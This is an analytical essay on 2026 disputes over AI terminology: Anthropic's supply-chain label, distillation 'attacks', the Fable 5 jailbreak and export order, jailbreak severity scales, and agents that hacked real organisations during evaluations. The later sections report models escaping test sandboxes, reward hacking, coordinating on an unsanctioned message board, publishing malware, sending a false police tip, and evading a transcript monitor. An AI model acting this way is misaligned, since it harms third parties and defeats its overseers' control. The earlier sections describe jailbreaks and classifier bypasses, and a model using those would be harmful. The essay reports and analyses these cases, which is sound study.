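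A practical argument supports the majority's position: a commander whose software refuses an order has a problem whether the supplier is a spy or a conscientious company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. That is a strong reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to use a power designed for saboteurs, which came with fewer protections for the supplier.

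The wording affected the outcome, but the courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin saw punishment for criticism, while Katsas saw a company that had refused an essential contract term. The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court cited "an active military conflict" when it declined to suspend the label in April. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Lin's opinion notes that the government conceded this is true of other AI models as well.

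Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Until then, the 2018 label stands. It is separate from the export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

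### What distillation is

Anthropic also used security language to accuse Chinese companies of copying Claude through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In classic distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher rates a picture as 70% likely to show a dog, 25% a wolf and 5% a cat, the student learns to produce the same probabilities, which carry more information than the label "dog". Chatbot customers usually see only text, so a rival has to send many questions, collect the answers and any visible reasoning, and train its own model to write similar text.

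AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Most forbid competitors to do the same with their answers.

Security researchers had long called copying a model through its public interface an "extraction attack". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) gave prominence to the newer phrase "distillation attack", though others may have used it first. In the post, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also acknowledged that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method".

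News reports used other descriptions, each of which suggests a different remedy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) presented the conduct as a violation of the terms of service, and Fortune (2026) noted the blurred line between it and "industry standard practice". Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) reported accusations of "copying", while Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) used the economic term "freeriding".

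| Description | Remedy it suggests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | Close the accounts and sue for breach of contract | Defendants are abroad, and courts may not enforce every term |
| Copying | Sue under copyright or trade secret law | Copyright may not protect text that a machine wrote |
| Free-riding | Raise prices, limit use or sell licences | Buyers can hide who they are |
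| Attack | Share threat intelligence and impose sanctions | Ordinary research may fall under the same word |

### From company post to government advisory

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). In its opening pages the agencies prefer "malicious distillation" and "campaigns" to "attack". They also say distillation is generally legitimate and useful.

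They still issued the warning as a cybersecurity advisory, which directed it to network defenders rather than trade or copyright officials. (The word "domain" may have similarly influenced who would defend military networks.) They also wrote that the Chinese companies gained "unauthorized access", "consequently violating" the terms of use. This resembles the theory that failed in Lori Drew's case, where prosecutors treated a breach of MySpace's terms as a computer crime. Issuing an advisory doesn't charge anyone with a crime, but a prosecutor who used its wording would face the same objection.

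Some of the detail is unreliable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. This discrepancy does not refute the general accusation, which several companies made based on their own records.

Congress also took up the issue. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on an October proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies counter these attacks. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supported a House bill, H.R. 8283, which she called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. She also wanted the government to put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before sending them American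 technology.

### Does it deserve a security word?

The case for using a security term for distillation rests on how the companies behaved. According to the agencies, they used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them, and checked the model's answers for signs of countermeasures. Such evasion is unusual in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic adds that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks may spread without them.

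A lawsuit would also come late and might achieve little against a company in China. Detecting covert extraction depends on cooperation. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone, so the pattern shows only when someone compares many accounts, often across several companies and cloud providers. Firms already share information about hackers, and treating covert extraction as a security problem gives competitors a reason to share information about that too.

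"Attack" is still a poor definition for a law, because nobody damages the model and other customers can use it as before. A doctoral student who uses her own paid account to train a small model on 5,000 of a chatbot's answers may break the same clause as a company with thousands of false accounts. A rule covering the technique would apply to both, much as the Wassenaar definition of "intrusion software" covered penetration testers along with spyware companies. A rule against large-scale extraction through false identities would not apply to the student.

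Even that rule would miss some of the trade. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can buy records of other people's conversations with chatbots, which is harder to stop than direct extraction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese models that American firms were helping to supply the training data. Buyers of such records don't need false accounts, so limiting sales would do more to stop them than improving defences against intruders.

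Sanctions would also risk retaliation, since China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. The committee wants to "impose costs on illicit extraction", but it also recommends building an American alternative to the cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. American companies were adopting those models for their price, performance and flexibility, and a competitive domestic model would meet that demand regardless of the term Congress chose for distillation.

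## The "jailbreak" that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the "supply chain risk" label in court, the Commerce Department used a different law to bar foreigners from the company's two newest models. Within hours, nobody could use them. Officials cited a jailbreak as the reason. Anthropic said the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order, and some security specialists said it wasn't a jailbreak.

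### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its strongest models to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using those hacking skills.

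Some of these safeguards are classifiers, filters that run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger than in earlier launches.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune on June 15 that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. Kahn added that it was unclear why Amazon had run the tests or when it first told Anthropic.

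At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

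David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on Saturday. By the following week, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a June 18 letter from members of Congress questioning the Commerce Department about this new use of export law. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued.

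The government eased the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because Commerce had approved the people who would use it. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with an extra classifier.

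### How answering a question became an export

The Commerce Department normally controls exports of civilian technology by publishing rules. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

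Lutnick cited two legal provisions, neither of which requires anyone to have bypassed a safeguard. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Suppose a French engineer works in Chicago on a temporary visa. If her employer gives her the plans for an export-controlled machine, US law treats this as an export to France, even though the plans never leave the building. The rule would no longer apply to her if she became a lawful permanent resident.

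If she asks Fable 5 a question, her words travel to the computers that run the model. She receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The rule covers a "release" of technology or source code, so Commerce had to treat this exchange as a release.

Commerce's own past statements made that difficult. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software on a company's servers is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as targeting "mere usage".

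Commerce could reply that distillation changes this, because access might amount to a release if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule does not cover giving a foreigner a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of extraction alone has not been enough to make access a release before.

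In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered a theory based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology, and it plainly reaches the user. Under this theory, Commerce would be justified in blocking such answers to foreigners. To bar foreigners from asking anything at all, it would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

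A jailbreak and its seriousness would matter legally to that argument, but Lutnick did not make it in his letter. The letter covered the models themselves, for every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, whose governments are not on the list of military intelligence concerns. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework plausible on its face. A Harvard Law Review essay written afterwards described its backing as "novel and uncertain".

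So the word "jailbreak" does not appear to have had any legal effect in the order. Anthropic would have needed the same licence if officials had spoken of "a request that the filter missed" instead.

### One finding, several names

The word "jailbreak" was widely used outside the letter. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". He compared what the jailbreak enabled to a working "cyber weapon".

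Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

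Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable had helped repair the code, and the researchers had then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that test the repairs. She wrote that defenders do this every day and that it "is not a guardrail bypass".

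Others had described something much worse. Mayer Brown's summary of public reporting mentions access to unrestricted abilities such as finding "zero-day" flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote simply, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that Fable's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". A reader who knew only the word "jailbreak" could easily have imagined that all of Mythos's abilities had become available.

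| Who | Their description | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | A serious jailbreak that Anthropic declined to fix | Preventing cyberattacks; justifying a sudden order against a company it was already fighting in court |
| Anthropic | Narrow and reproducible with weaker models | Restoring its main new product shortly after filing for a stock market listing |
| Amazon | A jailbreak that let Fable write demonstrations of flaws | Protecting its own systems; it also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models |
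| Moussouris | Ordinary defensive work | Her company helps organisations manage software flaws; she also sits on a Commerce advisory committee |
| Signers of the open letter | Nothing that other models could not do | Many use such models at work |

Amazon's view in the table comes from Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), which cited people familiar with the company's concerns. Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She was the only outside expert known to have read the report, so most signers of the open letter were relying on their general knowledge of such models. Some signers worked for Anthropic's competitors, including Google, and had no commercial reason to help Anthropic.

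Anthropic later tested its claim about weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in the report. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious stake in this result, but the government never published evidence against it, and the open letter made the same point about GPT-5.5 and Kimi.

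### Narrow, universal and dangerous

Whether the finding was a jailbreak depends on what "meant to block" includes. Anthropic accepted the word but qualified it. On its account, the safeguards covered some harmless work as a precaution, and the technique got Fable to do some of that work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that this was "the system working as intended". Anthropic's version fits the usual definition better, since the model did something the company had set its filters to stop. But that definition covers a technique that gets past a precaution as well as one that releases a weapon.

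The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks does not solve this problem, because it concerns how many requests a jailbreak works for. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of an early universal jailbreak of ChatGPT that worked for both weapons and sexual content. Anthropic used "universal" for a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, which is a lower bar because those abilities all fall within one subject.

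A narrow jailbreak could be a disaster if it produced a working attack on a power grid, while a universal jailbreak of a weak model might do little harm. Calling the technique narrow was therefore a good answer to the claim that it had exposed the whole of Mythos, but it could not show that the exposed part was safe. The comparison with weaker models was the better defence.

Whether a jailbreak is narrow matters more for a general rule. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The evidence mostly supports this. In January 2026 testers spent more than 1,700 hours on its defences and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Universal jailbreaks were not rare either. CNAS records that Britain's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of testing. The institute also took only hours to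 develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks, although Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one.

### The comparison with Wassenaar

Moussouris saw the order as a repeat of the 2013 controls on "intrusion software", which restricted people who report and fix flaws as well as spyware companies. She joked about reviving the 1990s T-shirts, with the researchers' harmless-sounding request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back.

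The comparison is strongest on who is harmed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies around the world lost some of their ability to defend their networks when the models went down. Attackers could use other models, including downloadable foreign ones that the US cannot recall under its export rules. As with Wassenaar, finding a flaw serves both attackers and defenders.

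The cases differ in other ways. Dozens of states negotiated the Wassenaar wording, and the American version went out for public comment before it took effect. Lutnick's letter took effect on a Friday evening without consultation and lasted 18 days, whereas the Wassenaar repair took four years. The letter also stopped people from using a service, while Wassenaar controlled the transfer of tools and know-how. The shutdown did keep attackers from using Fable, at least briefly, and Moussouris conceded in July that it had "inconvenienced" Chinese companies too.

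Wassenaar's negotiators finally exempted people who share a flaw in order to get it fixed, and the letter of June 26 exempted trusted partners. Both fixes depend largely on who the recipient is. That is hard to apply to a public chatbot, because the company rarely knows whether a request comes from a bank's security team or from someone trying to rob the bank.

### How much did the old quarrel matter?

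Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February, when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) described public attacks on the company by Sacks, who had called it "woke", and by the Pentagon official Emil Michael. After the order, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. If this conflict caused the order, the word "jailbreak" affected only how the order was presented.

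Some evidence supports this. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had not led to an export order. Kahn's June 15 article also cites an Axios source who thought Anthropic's choice of reviewer had made things worse, because the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

Other evidence does not fit this explanation. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking skills, so a weakness in its safeguards was a reasonable concern. The government eased the order after two weeks and lifted it four days later, while the Pentagon's supply chain label stayed in place for months. OpenAI had no comparable feud with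 the administration. Yet on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported.

However, OpenAI limited its release after a request, while Anthropic received a letter threatening prosecution. Most likely, fear of the model's abilities made some intervention probable, and distrust between the two sides made it sudden and harsh. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) thought Sacks might be right but added that the mistrust surely influenced such decisions. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether this was a legal campaign against one company or "extreme national-security hawkery".

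Anthropic's vocabulary may also have contributed. The company had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly, and had advertised the safeguards that separated Fable from Mythos. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition in press releases should expect a government to believe it eventually. He exaggerated what the press releases said, but a company that says its safeguards protect the public from a dangerous tool can expect alarm when someone reports a way around them.

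The effect of the word "jailbreak" is easier to see in how the order ended, because the word implies a hole that can be patched. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Anthropic then spent two weeks blocking a behaviour that it considered routine defensive work and that its competitors' models still offered. If officials had described the finding as an overcautious filter letting a harmless request through, a patch would have made little sense.

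### The patch and its cost

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the report more than 99% of the time, and Fable passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

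In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that debugging is the daily work of defence and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. She compared the result with the encryption controls of the 1990s, when browsers shipped with weak ciphers that attackers then exploited. She also thought that other American companies would now adopt oversensitive filters to avoid similar orders. Neither she nor Anthropic published figures on how many more requests the new classifier blocks, so it is unknown how much it slows defenders.

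Besides the patch, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick's praise for the company's work on "risks associated with the Covered Models", and in the same letter he noted its commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards had not been a glaring weakness, and the wider promises may have mattered as much as the patch.

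### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the dispute had become a crisis because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first version, published after Fable's return, is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

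Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- **Capability gain**, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
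- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published prompt gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other axes are not scored. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the jailbreak reveals a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

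A sentence posted on social media might make a model run dozens of checks that any free security scanner already performs. This jailbreak would be broad, easy and public, but it would rate CJS-0. Another jailbreak might take an expert months to find and work only once, but reveal an unknown flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use. It would score low on three axes, but assessors could still raise it to a high level. News reports would probably call the first jailbreak "universal" and the second "narrow".

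Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, it would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today provides no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the other available tools have changed.

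The scale therefore has the same moving baseline as other measures of uplift. It also favours Anthropic, which wrote it. The Amazon finding would apparently rate CJS-0 because weaker models could reproduce it, and that rating would have supported Anthropic's position in June. This does not make the rule wrong, since a government gains little by withdrawing one of many models that do the same thing. But because Anthropic wrote the scale during the dispute, someone else needs to check the scores.

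### The model from software flaws

The scale follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry has used since 2005 to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a shared way to describe severity, so that people know what to deal with first.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, complained in daniel.haxx.se's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) that CVSS reduces a flaw to a few ticked boxes and a number. A single number is bound to mislead for software used in many settings, because the same flaw may be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another. Experts interviewed by CyberScoop thought most criticism of CVSS was unwarranted and still valued it as a quick guide. A rough guide is enough to decide which flaw to repair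 first, but it would be a weak basis for switching off a product that millions of people use.

CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, four days before Anthropic announced its draft. Both have four axes, which partly overlap.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an attacker | Capability gain | Unlocks, including how much harm the content could do |
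| Range of requests | Breadth, across hacking tasks | Universality, across unrelated subjects too |
| Skill and effort needed | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Length of the task | No separate axis | Depth, from one reply to long work by an AI agent |

Depth is a useful addition because an attack on a real network takes many steps, and a technique that gets one forbidden answer may fail when the model has to work through fifty. CNAS's scale also covers chemical and biological weapons, whereas CJS applies only to hacking.

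The larger disagreement is about who should do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and then match the response to the risk. Responses would range from a patch to identity checks and, for the worst cases, an end to public access. If this process had existed in June, officials could have learned before they wrote to Anthropic whether GPT-5.5 did the same thing.

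### Since July

On November 10 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS and listed capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These three are close to three of the CJS axes. The industry has taken up the general approach, but it is unclear how far governments will rely on a proposal from the companies' own association.

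Adam Gleave of the testing organisation FAR.AI and his co-authors argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in AI Frontiers, that companies judge the severity of jailbreaks reported in their own models and have reason to play it down. Researchers often have to contact staff they know personally to get a finding noticed. Anthropic now has an open channel for reports of hacking jailbreaks, though it does not pay for them, and a much more restricted one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave and his co-authors attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June order, because the weapons risk is no smaller than the hacking risk.

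FAR.AI has also tried a measure that does not depend on a company's judgement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. The test came after Anthropic's patch, so it does not show how the original Fable would have done, and a cheap jailbreak matters less if the model is less capable. But the test does allow a comparison between companies, which Commerce did not offer when it singled out one of them.

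## "Misalignment", "rogue" and "hacked": naming what AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models, during tests of their hacking skills, had broken into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents differed from jailbreaks, which require a person who wants an answer that the model's maker wants to withhold. Both companies eventually called the break-ins "misalignment", while journalists wrote that the models had "gone rogue" or "hacked" the organisations.

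### Aligned with whom?

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone building a machine they cannot easily stop should make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. In the 2000s some researchers with similar worries wrote about "friendly AI". The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the phrase "value alignment" from about 2014, and "alignment" alone soon became the usual term. Economists and managers already talked about aligning an employee's interests with an employer's, so the word suited someone who acts on another's behalf.

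The word "misalignment" leaves open whose wishes count. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. But a model's developer, its user and the owner of a website it visits may want different things. The philosopher Iason Gabriel pointed out in 2020 that even one person's instructions to a machine may differ from what that person intends, and also from what is good for them.

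"Misaligned" also leaves unclear where the fault lies. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to cut a supplier's bill, and the agent gets into the supplier's computer and changes the price. The fault may be in the agent's aims, if training taught it to pursue low bills by any means. The agent may instead have a sound aim but use unacceptable means. Or the fault may be in the instructions, if the manager forgot to set any limits. Under Christiano's definition, an agent that misunderstood the manager would be aligned but mistaken.

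### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, and that it did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. The models got onto the internet anyway and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers.

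In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. "Incident" doesn't identify who was responsible, and "hyperfocused" makes the fault sound like too much diligence. The legal news site Above the Law was blunter in its title, *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was also blunter, describing a "multi-day hack" that the agents coordinated on an "unsanctioned" message board.

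OpenAI's August technical report uses two vocabularies for the same events. In the security chapter, OpenAI describes an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which combines military language with the central phrase of the CFAA, and recommends overlapping defences. In the alignment chapter, it describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", and the remedies include better training.

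The second chapter explains more. The test had 898 exercises, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also blamed "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. "Hacking" here means cheating, not breaking in. In training, one agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software had copied the hidden original instead, and the training process rewarded the perfect match. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

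*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company still considers the problem "mostly prosaic". The post finds OpenAI's account too mild, whereas most critics of the word "rogue" think it sounds too menacing to the public.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 it reported three incidents. Claude models had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a hacker has to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left them connected.

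The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the internet access to a "misconfiguration". It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reported instead that the models "went rogue and hacked three organizations".

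Ross McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, was closer to Anthropic's view and repeated an earlier judgement that the OpenAI case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the possibility that the disclosure was marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI: "We got 3."

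In September Anthropic withdrew its diagnosis, after studying the first three cases more closely and finding a fourth, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

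Anthropic regretted its strong claims about what Claude had believed. The models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, and the company had accepted this as true. When it later tested a monitoring program on the transcripts, the program made the same mistake with Mythos 5 and missed the incident.

In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. "Misconfiguration" could not explain this case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

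### Meta, Google and a police website

CNN's headline in August was "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". The Indian Express's headline in September was "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI". Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

"Breakout" is a prison metaphor, like "jailbreak", but it implies that the prisoner escaped without a helper. It fits OpenAI's case, in which agents got past controls that the company had built to contain them. It fits Anthropic's July cases poorly, because those models used a connection that somebody had left open.

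Anthropic chose a milder phrase on October 9, when it reported "unintended model actions" during tests and internal use. Claude had acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Business Times called this "misbehaviour". Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, and the tip was marked as spam. The police directed their complaint at the company, calling its two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

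### What each word suggests

| Word | Likely cause | Who seems responsible | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misconfiguration" | A faulty test environment | Whoever built or checked it | Seal the environment |
| "Misaligned" | What the model learned in training | The model, and then its developer | Retrain and test the model |
| "Unintended actions" | Unclear | Nobody in particular | Unclear |
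| "Breakout" | Weak confinement | The model and its keepers | Stronger barriers |
| "Rogue" | A model that defies its owners | The model | Supervise it or switch it off |
| "Hacked" | A deliberate intrusion | An offender | Prosecution or damages |

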